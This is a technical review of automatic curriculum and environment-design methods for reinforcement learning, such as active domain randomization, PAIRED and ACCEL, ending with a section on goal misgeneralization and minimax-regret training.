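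In this run, the sampler drew engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, or 65% of training. Between 650,000 and 800,000 steps it favoured strong engines, and by the end of that period the agent could land with all of them. It then favoured weak engines, and the agent improved with those until training ended. Mehta and colleagues explain that the sampler switched because the discriminator could no longer recognise landings with strong engines and so stopped rewarding the sampler for them.

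In the pusher task, an arm has to move a puck to a target. At the default setting, the puck stops as soon as the arm stops pushing, but with less friction and damping it keeps sliding. Only about a quarter of the training range produces a sliding puck. The learned sampler drew the most slippery part of the training range more often. The test regions were even more slippery, and its agents did better than uniformly trained ones in all but one of them. The uniformly trained agents improved on slippery pucks early in training and then got worse. Agents trained with the learned sampler also had setbacks, but recovered.

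The reacher has to touch a target with the tip of its arm. In the hard test, gravity can pull the arm into a position from which the motors are too weak to lift it. Results on this test varied widely with uniform sampling and less with active domain randomization.

Mehta and colleagues then ran the trained policies on small physical robot arms without further training. They varied the motor torque in the reaching task and the puck's friction in the pushing task. At each setting, they tested five policies per method on 25 random goals each, for a total of 125 attempts per method. Active domain randomization did as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less. This matters on a real robot, where one bad policy can break something, though five policies per method give only a rough estimate of the variation.

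### Where the agent trains, and in what order

A trained sampler can be reused to train a new agent. In one lander experiment, Mehta and colleagues kept the particles and discriminator from a finished run and restarted training with an untrained agent. The new agent ended up landing across more of the range than the original had, though it learned more slowly at the default strength. They contrast this with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a trained adversary disturbs the agent with forces and, they argue, would overpower an untrained agent.

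This result suggests that the sampler does not have to be trained together with the agent. The saved particles presumably produced mostly weak engines from the start, yet an untrained agent still did well with them, as it did with the hand-picked range. The benefit on the lander may therefore come more from which environments the agent trains on than from when it trains on them.

An experiment in Mehta's thesis suggests the opposite. One agent trained for 500,000 steps with engine strengths from 18 to 20 and then for 500,000 with strengths from 8 to 10, while another trained in the reverse order. Over ten runs each, starting with strong engines gave better and much more stable results. This is also the order that the learned sampler had found. However, the more successful agents had practised with weak engines last, so they had less time to forget the hardest skill to learn. The experiment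 can't separate this effect from a benefit of starting with easy tasks.

Mehta's own explanation is gradient interference, which happens when an update that improves landing with one engine makes landing with another worse. The thesis measures it by the cosine similarity of two gradients,

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / ( ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ )

which is 1 when both engines call for the same change to the policy and negative when they call for conflicting ones. Under uniform sampling, large groups of engine strengths conflicted early in training. Conflicts were rarer with engines from 8 to 11, at least until the end of training, and under active domain randomization they became fewer between the halfway point and the three-quarter mark.

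Other measurements in the thesis don't fit. The better agents appeared to end at local minima of the return, where one would expect them to be near a local maximum, and they took a rougher path there than the worse agents did. Mehta also calls for a rigorous test before anyone relies on the link between low interference and good results, which is so far a correlation based on noisy estimates from a single small task.

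### Does different behaviour mean difficulty?

The method treats an environment as hard for the agent if the agent behaves differently there than in the reference environment. Mehta and colleagues argue that as the agent gets better in a proposed environment, its transitions become harder to tell from those in the reference environment. This isn't generally true, because transitions also depend on the physics. A burn at strength 20 changes the lander's velocity 54% more than the same burn at strength 13, and a burn at strength 8 changes it 38% less. A good discriminator could infer the engine's strength from a single burn, however well the agent lands, and would keep rewarding the sampler for engines the agent had already mastered.

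By this measure, the strongest engine differs more from the default than the weakest one does. A sampler rewarded only for unfamiliar physics would therefore choose strong engines first, as the real one did. But its reward for choosing them would not fall, since the physics stays the same, whereas the real sampler moved away once the agent could land with strong engines. The discriminator was a small network with two layers of 128 units, and it may have detected mainly coarse signs of trouble, such as odd speeds and angles. The lander results are therefore some evidence that the reward tracks difficulty, but they come from one task with one parameter.

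The inference also fails in the opposite direction. A beginner agent that crashes in much the same way at strengths 13 and 9 produces similar transitions in both environments, so the discriminator can barely distinguish them, although both are too hard for the agent. This may partly explain why sampling stayed nearly uniform for so long. In general, the method can't detect a weakness that the agent also has in the reference environment.

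Easier environments can look different too, and how much this matters depends on where the default setting lies. In the pusher task, the default is the easiest corner of the training range, so every departure from it makes the task harder. In the reacher task, the default torque is the lowest in the training range, so every change in torque gives the arm stronger motors, while the hard test uses the default torque. If the reference environment was the default setting, as the authors define it, the search pushed torque upward, which presumably made the task easier. The thesis gives no sampling frequencies for this task, so it isn't clear that the good results there came from finding hard environments.

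There is also a feedback loop between the sampler and the discriminator. With equal amounts of data from both sources, an ideal discriminator would give a transition x the probability

D(x) = p_rand(x) / ( p_rand(x) + p_ref(x) )

where p_ref is its frequency in the reference environment and p_rand its frequency across everything the sampler proposes. Suppose steep tilts make up 10% of transitions in the reference environment and with most other engines, but 30% at strength 9. If the sampler proposes strength 9 a tenth of the time, tilts make up 12% of the randomized data, and D for a tilt is 0.12/0.22, or 0.55. If it proposes strength 9 half the time, the figures are 20% and 0.67. The reward for strength 9 has gone up only because the sampler chose it more often. The repulsion between particles and the random restarts limit this effect, and in the lander run it was too weak to trap the sampler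 at strong engines.

A direct test would compare the discriminator's scores with the agent's returns at each engine strength, or replace the discriminator with a score based on returns and check whether the results get worse. Mehta's thesis does neither, although one of its chapters tries to explain why the method works. The 2019 paper justifies the discriminator by saying that reinforcement learning has no supervised error to use as a measure of difficulty, but the agent's return is already available for every randomized episode because the agent trains on it. A better defence is that returns are hard to compare across environments, while a comparison of behaviour doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. For example, a perfect landing with a weak engine may burn more fuel and earn less than a mediocre landing with a strong one.

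The discriminator does not stop the sampler from choosing impossible environments, because the agent's behaviour in them is likely to look very unusual. An early lander run whose range extended down to a strength of 6 failed for this reason.

### Costs, and the choice of tests

The million-step budget counts only steps in randomized environments. Each randomized episode is paired with one in the reference environment, so a full run takes about two million simulator steps if the episodes are equally long. Uniform sampling needs no reference episodes, so it could train on twice as many randomized ones for the same amount of simulation. The comparison is fair if most of the computing time goes to updating the agent's network, but not if most of it goes to simulation.

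Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, object to active domain randomization's extra computation and its need for a reference environment. They also doubt the assumption that some parameter settings are more informative than others. In their tests with the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, large changes to the mass of the shins or the friction of the feet hardly affected performance, so there would be no hard values of those parameters to search for.

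Xu and colleagues' alternative, active dynamics preference, scores a setting by how wrong the critic's predictions are there. The score resembles positive value loss, but it uses the size of the errors, so it counts outcomes that are worse than predicted as well as better ones. The method also favours settings that the agent has seldom tried. With seven parameters varying, it raised the mean return from 1,738 under uniform sampling to 2,155 on a simulated walker, but only from 3,048 to 3,093 on the half-cheetah. The standard deviations were around 1,000 and 650 respectively. Xu and colleagues argue against active domain randomization but didn't test it. Their method also works best when some settings are more informative than others.

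The choice of tests also favours the learned sampler. All three simulated tasks have a test in or beyond the hard end of the training range, and a sampler that spends more time near that end should do well there even if it does worse elsewhere. Mehta and colleagues do report results for the whole range of engines and for the reference environments, and on the lander they found no drop in performance with strong engines. However, every method could land with strong engines, so the lander was unlikely to reveal a drop.

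### Reversing the reward

In a variant described in the thesis, Mehta replaces the reference rollouts with recordings from a target system, such as a real robot, and reverses the sign of the reward. The sampler is then rewarded for finding simulator settings in which the agent's behaviour resembles the recordings. The sign of the reward alone determines whether the same discriminator is used to find unfamiliar environments or to imitate a particular one. The variant also keeps the sampler close to particles from an earlier run of active domain randomization, so that it does not settle on a single setting.

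Mehta compared this variant with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the states and actions in a set of recordings. The variant scored slightly lower when the recordings were good, but much higher when they were misleading or few. All tests used a lander with engine strength 10. With a full set of recordings from that lander, imitation scored 218 and the variant 193. With recordings from a lander with strength 16, imitation scored −10.5 and the variant 146. With only ten recordings from the strength-10 lander, imitation scored 41 and the variant 98.

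### Letting the agent set its own goals

Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, drop the discriminator and reward the sampler according to time. Their method has two policies, which they name Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the reference environment and stops after t_A steps, and the state it has reached becomes the goal. A particle then proposes an environment, and Bob tries to reach the same goal there, taking t_B steps. The particles and the part of Alice that decides when to stop both receive the reward

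r = 0.2 × max( 0, t_B − t_A )

If Alice takes 20 steps and Bob takes 70, the reward is 10. If stronger motors let Bob finish in 15 steps, the reward is 0, however different the movement looks. The sampler therefore gets no reward for environments that are merely different or easier, which removes a main weakness of the discriminator. The method still needs a reference environment because Alice acts in it.

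The formula does not discourage impossible environments. If Bob never reaches the goal and the episode runs to its limit of 100 steps, the reward is 16, the highest possible for that goal. Yet when Raparthy and colleagues trained with a range that included physically unstable pucks, their sampler avoided those settings, whereas uniform sampling kept drawing them. They argue that goals stay within reach because Alice acts with an earlier copy of Bob's policy. That would explain why the goals are reachable, but not why the sampler avoids unstable pucks.

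In simulation, Raparthy and colleagues trained four agents per method on the reacher with eight parameters and on a pusher with one, the puck's friction. On the hard test settings, their method ended closer to the target than uniform sampling or self-set goals in an unchanging environment did. On the reacher, its results also varied less between runs than those of the original active domain randomization. The original method had the better results on the physical pusher, but this comparison is weak because they couldn't enter their laboratory and took the older figures from the 2019 paper, for which researchers had changed the friction by hand with lubricant on the table and paper around the object.

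### Choosing tasks for an agent that adapts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy that can adjust to a new task after very little practice. In the version used here, the policy practises a task briefly, updates once, and is then evaluated. The choice of training tasks matters a good deal. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated point to move to random goals. When they drew each goal coordinate from the usual range of −0.5 to 0.5, all five training runs converged, but only one did when the range was −2 to 2.

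One paper adapts active domain randomization by having the discriminator compare the agent's behaviour before and after the update. The particles earn more reward when the discriminator can recognise the later behaviour. This needs no reference environment or additional rollouts, because the agent has to produce both kinds of episode anyway. The paper lists this saving as an advantage over the original method.

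However, the reward was meant to find tasks where the update fails to help or does harm, and the discriminator can also detect when the update works very well, so the sampler can be rewarded for those tasks too. The results were mixed. The learned sampler clearly improved the point's ability to reach new goals and made training more stable. For the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it made no visible difference in reaching goals and an insignificant difference in running at a set speed. Results were somewhat more consistent for a humanoid that had to run in a given direction, but the learned sampler didn't stop the update from making already poor performance worse.

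### Rewarding the sampler for errors on images

*VADRA* (Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani, 2018) developed a similar idea for computer vision a few months before active domain randomization appeared. The learner is a network that classifies images or finds objects in them, and the sampler controls the program that generates the training images, for example by choosing where to put a car in a street scene. The program produces the correct label with each image, so the learner's error can be computed directly, and the method needs neither a discriminator nor a reference environment. The learner is trained to minimize this error and the sampler to maximize it. The paper prints the sampler's reward with a minus sign, which would favour easy images, but the stated objective and the results both indicate that the sampler is meant to favour hard ones.

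The sampler learned to place objects far from the camera or partly out of view. In a test with twelve kinds of object, it concentrated on pairs that the learner confused, such as cars and buses, and raised mean accuracy on real images from 25.5% to 27.1%. Accuracy on bicycles rose from 3% to 12%, but accuracy on trains fell from 55% to 48% because the learner saw fewer trains.

Khirodkar and colleagues trained car detectors for two surveillance scenes and, unlike Mehta and colleagues, also varied the amount of training data. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

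| Training images per scene | Scene 1, uniform | Scene 1, learned sampler | Scene 2, uniform | Scene 2, learned sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| 10,000 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

With 5,000 images, the learned sampler outperformed uniform sampling, especially in the second scene, where many cars are partly cut off. With 10,000, it did slightly worse, and the authors suggest that uniform sampling had by then produced enough hard examples by chance. Uniform sampling with 10,000 images also beat the learned sampler with 5,000 in both scenes. If the same is true of robot training, using the reference rollouts for more uniform training could cancel much of the advantage that active domain randomization showed at a million steps.

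## Teacher-student training: choosing tasks by progress or regret

Most curricula start with easy tasks and move on to hard ones. Active domain randomization and similar samplers often produce the same order, even though they look for environments that the agent handles badly, because they keep measuring difficulty and change their choices as the agent learns. In the lander run that Mehta and colleagues describe, nobody had ranked the engines beforehand, but the sampler favoured strong engines until the agent could land with all of them, and then moved to weak ones.

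The two approaches still choose differently when hard tasks give no reward at all. Suppose a maze consists of rooms in a row with a reward only at the end, and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of getting through each room. It finishes a one-room maze once in ten attempts and a four-room maze once in 10,000. A sampler that picks the task with the lowest return will choose four rooms, and the agent will learn almost nothing. But if practice in a single room raises the chance per room to 90%, the agent will finish four rooms 66% of the time. Matiisen and colleagues point out that the experience needed to find a reward by random exploration grows exponentially with the number of steps to it. The lander gains or loses reward at every step, which is probably why an untrained agent could start with the weakest engines and still do well.

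Language models that work from images face the same problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, report that a model averaged 13.5 points on a set of single-turn tasks when given only images, and 31.7 when also given the key facts about each scene as text. Early training rarely produces a reward without such aids, so Zhu and colleagues start with them and remove them in stages. Within each stage, they also make the tasks larger, for example by using a bigger grid.

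With a hand-made curriculum of this kind, someone has to rank the tasks, decide when the agent has mastered one, and keep mixing in old tasks so that it doesn't forget them. A teacher that responds to the student's results can do all this automatically, but it needs a rule for choosing tasks.

### Following learning progress

Matiisen and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the best one found so far. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, each task is a machine, and its payout r is the change in the student's score since it last trained on that task. The teacher keeps a running average Q for each task i:

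Q(i) ← α r + (1 − α) Q(i)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old results lose weight in the average. With α = 0.1, if a task's average is 0.02 and its score has just risen by 0.12, the average becomes 0.03. The teacher usually picks the task whose average is largest in absolute value, and sometimes picks one at random.

The changes in a task's score add up to its last score minus its first, so a teacher that maximized its total reward would maximize the sum of the student's final scores. The score on the hardest task alone would be a more natural aim, but the student may fail at that task for so long that the teacher gets no useful signal. The teacher also has only one training run in which to learn, so Matiisen and colleagues use a simple rule that picks the next task without planning further ahead.

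The method was tested on adding decimal numbers and on mazes in Minecraft. In the first addition test, a single setting fixed the maximum length of both numbers, and the teachers beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum on nine-digit sums. When the two lengths varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat.

The Minecraft curriculum had five stages, from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. A student that trained only on the last stage made no progress. Uniform sampling across the five stages worked, but slowly, because it included easy mazes without concentrating on them. With the automatic teacher, the student learned about ten times faster than with uniform sampling and roughly matched a hand-made schedule of two million steps. These results come from three runs per method.

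A larger Minecraft experiment, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), tested whether the teacher should count drops in performance as well as gains. The agent discovered 82 kinds of item when the teacher counted both and 79 when it counted only gains. The totals are close, but training was unstable when the teacher counted only gains, with many cycles of forgetting and rediscovery.

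A separate average for each task is impossible when environment parameters vary continuously. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas and colleagues group similar settings instead. Their method, ALP-GMM, has these steps:

1. The student trains in 250 random environments.
2. After each episode, the teacher computes absolute learning progress by comparing the reward with the one from the most similar earlier environment.
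3. The teacher fits a Gaussian mixture to the latest 250 settings and their progress. The mixture describes the points as two to ten overlapping clouds, and a statistical criterion selects the number.
4. For the next 250 episodes, the teacher draws a random setting 20% of the time. Otherwise it picks a cloud with probability proportional to the cloud's average progress and draws a setting from it. It then returns to step 3.

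If three clouds have average progress of 60, 30 and 10, they get 48%, 24% and 8% of the episodes, and random settings get the remaining 20%.

Portelas and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. One version had legs half the normal length, which made most of the tracks impossible. After 20 million steps, this short-legged walker had mastered 14.9% of the test tracks with ALP-GMM, compared with 8.6% with an older progress-based method and significantly less with random sampling. A hand-made curriculum, which relied on knowing where the easy tracks were, exceeded 20%. With the normal walker, the hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps but then fell back, and ALP-GMM finished ahead.

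These tests varied two parameters. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ALP-GMM did poorly with eight. One likely reason is that a grid of 250 points has about 16 values per parameter when there are two parameters, but only about two when there are eight.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, choose by success rate instead of progress. Their agent has to reach various positions and gets a reward only on arrival. A goal qualifies for training if the current success rate p satisfies

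0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9

The lower limit ensures that the agent gets some reward to learn from, and the upper limit moves it on from goals it has mastered. Any lower limit up to 0.25 and any upper limit of 0.75 or higher gave essentially the same result.

Random draws may rarely hit a suitable goal, so a generator network G learns to propose them. The agent trains on the proposed goals together with some old ones, and its success rates then determine a label y for each goal, 1 if it qualifies and 0 if it doesn't. A second network D learns from these labels by minimizing

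E_g[ y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E_z[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

D thus learns to output 1 for suitable goals, and −1 for unsuitable ones and for anything that G produces from its random input z. G minimizes E_z[ D(G(z))² ], so it learns to produce goals that D rates at 0, halfway between the two. D is a discriminator, like the one in active domain randomization, but its labels come from measured success rates.

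Among the five example environments, this rule keeps B, which the agent has half learned, and E, the game of chance. Florensa and colleagues exclude cases like E by assuming that some policy can reliably reach every reachable goal. Portelas and colleagues object that intermediate difficulty does not guarantee progress, so the rule can keep choosing goals at which the agent never improves.

### Adversaries that lower the return

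An adversarial teacher tries to reduce the student's return. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), two policies act at every time step. The agent, called the protagonist, chooses an action a¹, and the adversary chooses a disturbance a², such as a push on the robot's body. With μ for the protagonist's policy and ν for the adversary's, the aim is

max over μ, min over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ) ]

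Such a game is called zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

Pushing a robot can have a similar effect to changing an environment parameter such as its mass. A heavier robot accelerates less under the same motor command, as if a force were holding it back. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats adversarial forces as a way to represent changes in friction or mass, and *Taming the Adversary* (2026) cites evidence that training against forces also helps with changed parameters.

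The adversary's strength needs a limit, because the largest possible disturbance is almost always its best choice, as *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. That paper adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward to favour the smallest disturbance that still makes the agent fail. The adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which makes training unstable, according to *Taming the Adversary*.

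Dennis and colleagues removed the limit in an experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper, where an adversary applied extra torque to the joints. Over 300 training iterations, they raised the maximum extra torque from 10% of the agent's own strength to 100%. After that, an adversary trained to minimize return kept the agent's reward at zero.

### PAIRED: two students and a teacher

Dennis and colleagues solve this problem by changing the teacher's reward. Their method, PAIRED, uses a second student, the antagonist. It rewards both the teacher and the antagonist with the regret estimate described earlier, which is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The protagonist learns to close this gap. If neither student can solve an environment, the teacher receives no reward.

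The same reward can favour easy environments over hard ones. Suppose an agent that solves a maze gets a return of 1 minus 0.01 per step, and one that fails gets 0. The antagonist solves a short maze in 10 steps and a long one in 60, while the protagonist fails at both. The teacher's reward is the difference between their returns, which is 0.9 for the short maze and 0.4 for the long one. Once the protagonist also solves the short maze in 10 steps, that difference falls to 0 and the long maze becomes the better choice. The teacher therefore proposes the easiest task that the protagonist can't yet do, which produces an easy-to-hard order without anyone specifying it. This depends on rewarding speed, because without the penalty per step both mazes would give the teacher the same reward.

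In the maze experiments, the teacher placed the agent, then the goal, and then one block at a time. Its mazes began with few blocks and short paths and gradually became more complex. Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on hand-designed mazes, with 10 trials for each of five training runs per method. In one maze, called Labyrinth, students trained by PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, those trained by a return-minimizing teacher in 10%, and those trained on uniformly random mazes in none. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's students succeeded in 18% of trials (nine of 50), and the other two groups never did.

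### The guarantee and its assumptions

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the protagonist's policy θ* has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

θ* ∈ argmin over θ of [ max over ξ of Regret(θ, ξ) ]

This is the minimax-regret policy, which under the assumptions given earlier succeeds wherever success is possible. The theorem assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. It also assumes that the teacher and the antagonist couldn't do better by changing their strategies together.

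The second assumption excludes a deadlock that can arise when neither student can solve a difficult maze, although some policy could. The teacher gains nothing by proposing the maze, because both students would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve it, because the teacher never proposes it. Since neither can do better by changing alone, the protagonist never sees the maze. Without this assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak.

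The theorem also does not imply that training will reach an equilibrium. Players that keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang et al., 2023) describes several obstacles in PAIRED. Both students change while the teacher is learning, so the same maze gives the teacher a different reward later. The teacher also has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any reward for a maze, then work out which choices mattered. In practice, it often settled on a narrow set of designs before training ended.

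A car-racing experiment, in which the teacher designed tracks by placing 12 control points, went wrong in another way. The protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up, even though both used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks. The tracks became much simpler after about two million steps, but after five million the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist managed easily. The teacher was rewarded for a large gap between the two students' performance, and easy tracks that only the antagonist could drive produced one. Because the protagonist didn't learn from these tracks, the gap stayed open and the teacher had no incentive to change them.

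Mediratta and colleagues tried rewarding more varied choices, replacing the learned teacher with random edits, and having the protagonist copy the antagonist's actions. With their changes, PAIRED outperformed the strongest selection-based method in car racing and roughly matched the best one in mazes.

### Selecting and editing environments

A teacher can also draw random environments and keep the useful ones instead of learning a generator. *Prioritized Level Replay* stores them in a buffer of limited size. The student plays a new random environment with a fixed probability and otherwise replays a stored one. A new environment enters the buffer if its score is high enough. The original version scores environments by the size of the critic's errors, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted.

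The method turns scores into probabilities by rank:

P_score(i) = (1/rank(i))^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rank(j))^(1/β)

The highest score has rank 1, and a lower temperature β makes high-ranked environments more likely to be sampled. For three environments, the probabilities in rank order are 55%, 27% and 18% with β = 1, and 73%, 18% and 8% with β = 0.5. Because only the order of the scores matters, an environment with an enormous score is sampled no more often than if it had barely ranked first. Some draws also go to environments that the student hasn't visited lately, as described earlier.

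In the robust version of their method, Jiang and colleagues train the student only on replayed environments and run it in new random ones only to score them. The student therefore trains on less data from the same amount of simulation. Training on the random environments as well would make the student partly optimize its average return over them, instead of optimizing only against the teacher's choice of high-regret environments. Jiang and colleagues proved that a student trained only on replayed environments follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches equilibrium. As with PAIRED, training isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and the method also has to estimate regret from imperfect scores.

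Random drawing becomes inefficient as environments get more complex. A maze with long winding corridors is unlikely to appear by chance, and the buffer can't improve on one that almost has them. ACCEL, the method introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds small random edits:

1. The buffer starts with simple environments, such as empty rooms.
2. The student trains in a high-scoring environment from the buffer.
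3. The method edits that environment, for example by adding or removing a few blocks.
4. The student runs in the edited version without learning from it, and the version enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

Edited mazes that are too easy or impossible should get low scores and be discarded, while useful ones become the starting point for further edits. Over many rounds, the mazes gain more blocks and longer solutions.

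The paper tested trained agents on random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps, ten times longer than in training. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53% of the mazes. Those trained with the robust version of Prioritized Level Replay solved 25%, and all the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

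A second test used the two-legged walker with five parameters. The agents faced the standard hard course and a set of extreme tracks with high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground.

| Method | Hard course solved | Extreme tracks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized Level Replay (robust version) | 21% | 1% |
| ALP-GMM | 20% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 65% | 12% |

The paper compares methods after equal numbers of policy updates, although some methods use more simulation per update. In its main walker experiment, with eight parameters, 30,000 updates took between one and two billion simulator steps, and ACCEL was at the top of that range. The extra steps favour ACCEL slightly but are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

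Part of the gain came from starting with simple environments. Editing improved results even when the first environments were random, but for the walker, starting with simple ones mattered more. This fits the old advice to train from easy to hard, but someone has to supply the simple environments, which the paper concedes may not always be possible. In hide-and-seek, for example, a room with furniture to hide behind may be easier for the agent than an empty one.

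### Active domain randomization as a teacher

Active domain randomization fits the same pattern, with a learned sampler as the teacher and the discriminator's score as its reward.

| Method | Source of environments | What the teacher favours | Treatment of impossible environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning | Fixed list | Fast change in score | Little attention, since the score stays flat |
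| ALP-GMM | Draws from fitted clouds | Fast change in reward | Little attention |
| Goal generation | Learned generator | Success rate of 0.1 to 0.9 | Excluded |
| Robust adversarial reinforcement learning | Learned disturbances | Low return | Favoured unless a designer limits the adversary |
| PAIRED | Learned generator | Gap between two students | No reward |
| Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL | Random draws, plus edits in ACCEL | High critic-based score | Low score if the critic expects failure |
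| Active domain randomization | Learned particles | Behaviour unlike that in the reference environment | Often favoured |

Dennis and colleagues say that active domain randomization learns which parameters reduce performance most relative to a reference environment, but its reward measures only a difference in behaviour.

PAIRED compares two agents in the same environment, while active domain randomization compares one agent's behavior in a sampled environment with its behavior in the default one. If the lander's engine is too weak for any policy, both of PAIRED's students crash and the gap between them is small. Active domain randomization gives its sampler a high reward for the same engine, because the agent still lands at the default setting. However, it doesn't have to train a second agent.

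### Teachers that look at more than one score

The teachers so far know little about the student beyond its results in individual environments. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give the teacher a profile of the student, consisting of its scores in 10 to 15 fixed test environments. The teacher reads this profile, sets the parameters of the next training environment, and receives a reward after the student has trained there:

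R = Σᵢ ωᵢ − η · cv(ω)

Here ωᵢ is the change in the student's score in test environment i, cv is the standard deviation of these changes divided by the size of their mean, and η is a constant. Changes of 0.2 and 0.2 have the same sum as changes of 0.3 and 0.1, but cv is 0 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second, so the formula favors even improvement. The formula works poorly when gains and losses almost cancel. For changes of 0.11 and −0.10, cv is about 30, so the cv term would far outweigh the first term unless η were tiny.

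This reward counts improvement in environments other than the one the student has just trained in. A teacher can therefore learn to choose an easy task because it prepares the student for harder ones, a benefit that separate scores for each environment don't capture. However, the teacher needs to learn from many training runs, each with a new student. Li and colleagues used 50 students with 50 environments each, 2,500 in all, and added synthetic records from a generative model.

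They tested the method on the walker, mazes, and the lunar lander with varying gravity, wind and turbulence. With only 50 environments per student, it outperformed ACCEL, PAIRED and uniform sampling on all three. However, ACCEL was designed for much longer training. Each student here received 1,000 policy updates, compared with 30,000 in the original walker experiment. The results therefore support training a teacher when someone needs many students and each can practice only a little. For a single agent, the extra training needed for the teacher would probably outweigh the benefit.

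In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the teacher is a language model that writes environments as computer programs. The student has to learn Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat in which it needs basic skills before it can attempt advanced ones. The system, DiCode, picks an earlier environment that the student solves at least half the time, but only if the student solves each of its existing variants less than 25% of the time. It gives the model a description of that environment and the student's success rates, and the model writes a new variant. One environment taught the student to make iron armour with extra supplies and workstations already in place, and a later variant removed these aids. The student always spends 20% of its training in the real game.

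After two billion steps, the student's mean return in unseen worlds was 48.55, against 41.59 for the best alternative, which was ordinary training on the default game without a curriculum. The student defeated one late-game enemy in 15% of episodes and another in 11%, while the other methods never defeated either. Prioritized Level Replay and Sampling for Learnability, which selects by p(1 − p), did no better than ordinary training, although they could only choose between random maps and could not change the rules or the starting supplies.

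The authors removed parts of the system to find out what mattered:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Random choice of earlier environment | 46.44 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the environment | 42.82 |
| Model receives no information about the student | 41.12 |

When the model had no information about the student, training on its environments worked no better than ordinary training, so variety alone evidently wasn't enough. Choosing the earlier environment at random lowered the average by only two points, but success against the two late-game enemies fell to 0.6% and 0.1%. A good sequence of tasks seems to matter most for skills that depend on many earlier ones.

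### Rare environments and the wrong goal

The choice of environments can also affect which goal an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

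The paper's first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it may stop at this one when α ≤ ε. With α = 1%, the mouse can ignore the cheese and still get 99% of the achievable return.

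By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return under any mixture of the available environments. The agent sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and so in any mixture of them. But minimizing the worst-case regret is much stricter than getting close to the best average return, and the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to do.

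Experiments tested this on three tasks. In the corner task, agents trained on random mazes learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. Every regret-based method tested learned the intended goal when only 1% of the mazes did, because each method replayed these rare mazes more often. The most robust combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a program computed by solving each maze. It learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every non-zero share of rare mazes tested, down to 0.001%.

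Exact regret is rarely available, and using estimates can make training worse. In the third task, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy, but the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it estimated regret as the highest return so far minus the current average. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate was too low in the mazes where it needed more practice.

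The theoretical and experimental results also depend on the teacher being able to reach the rare environments and on the reward there being correct. In these tests, ACCEL's standard edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. When the edits could move it, ACCEL prevented the error even when the original training set contained no mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

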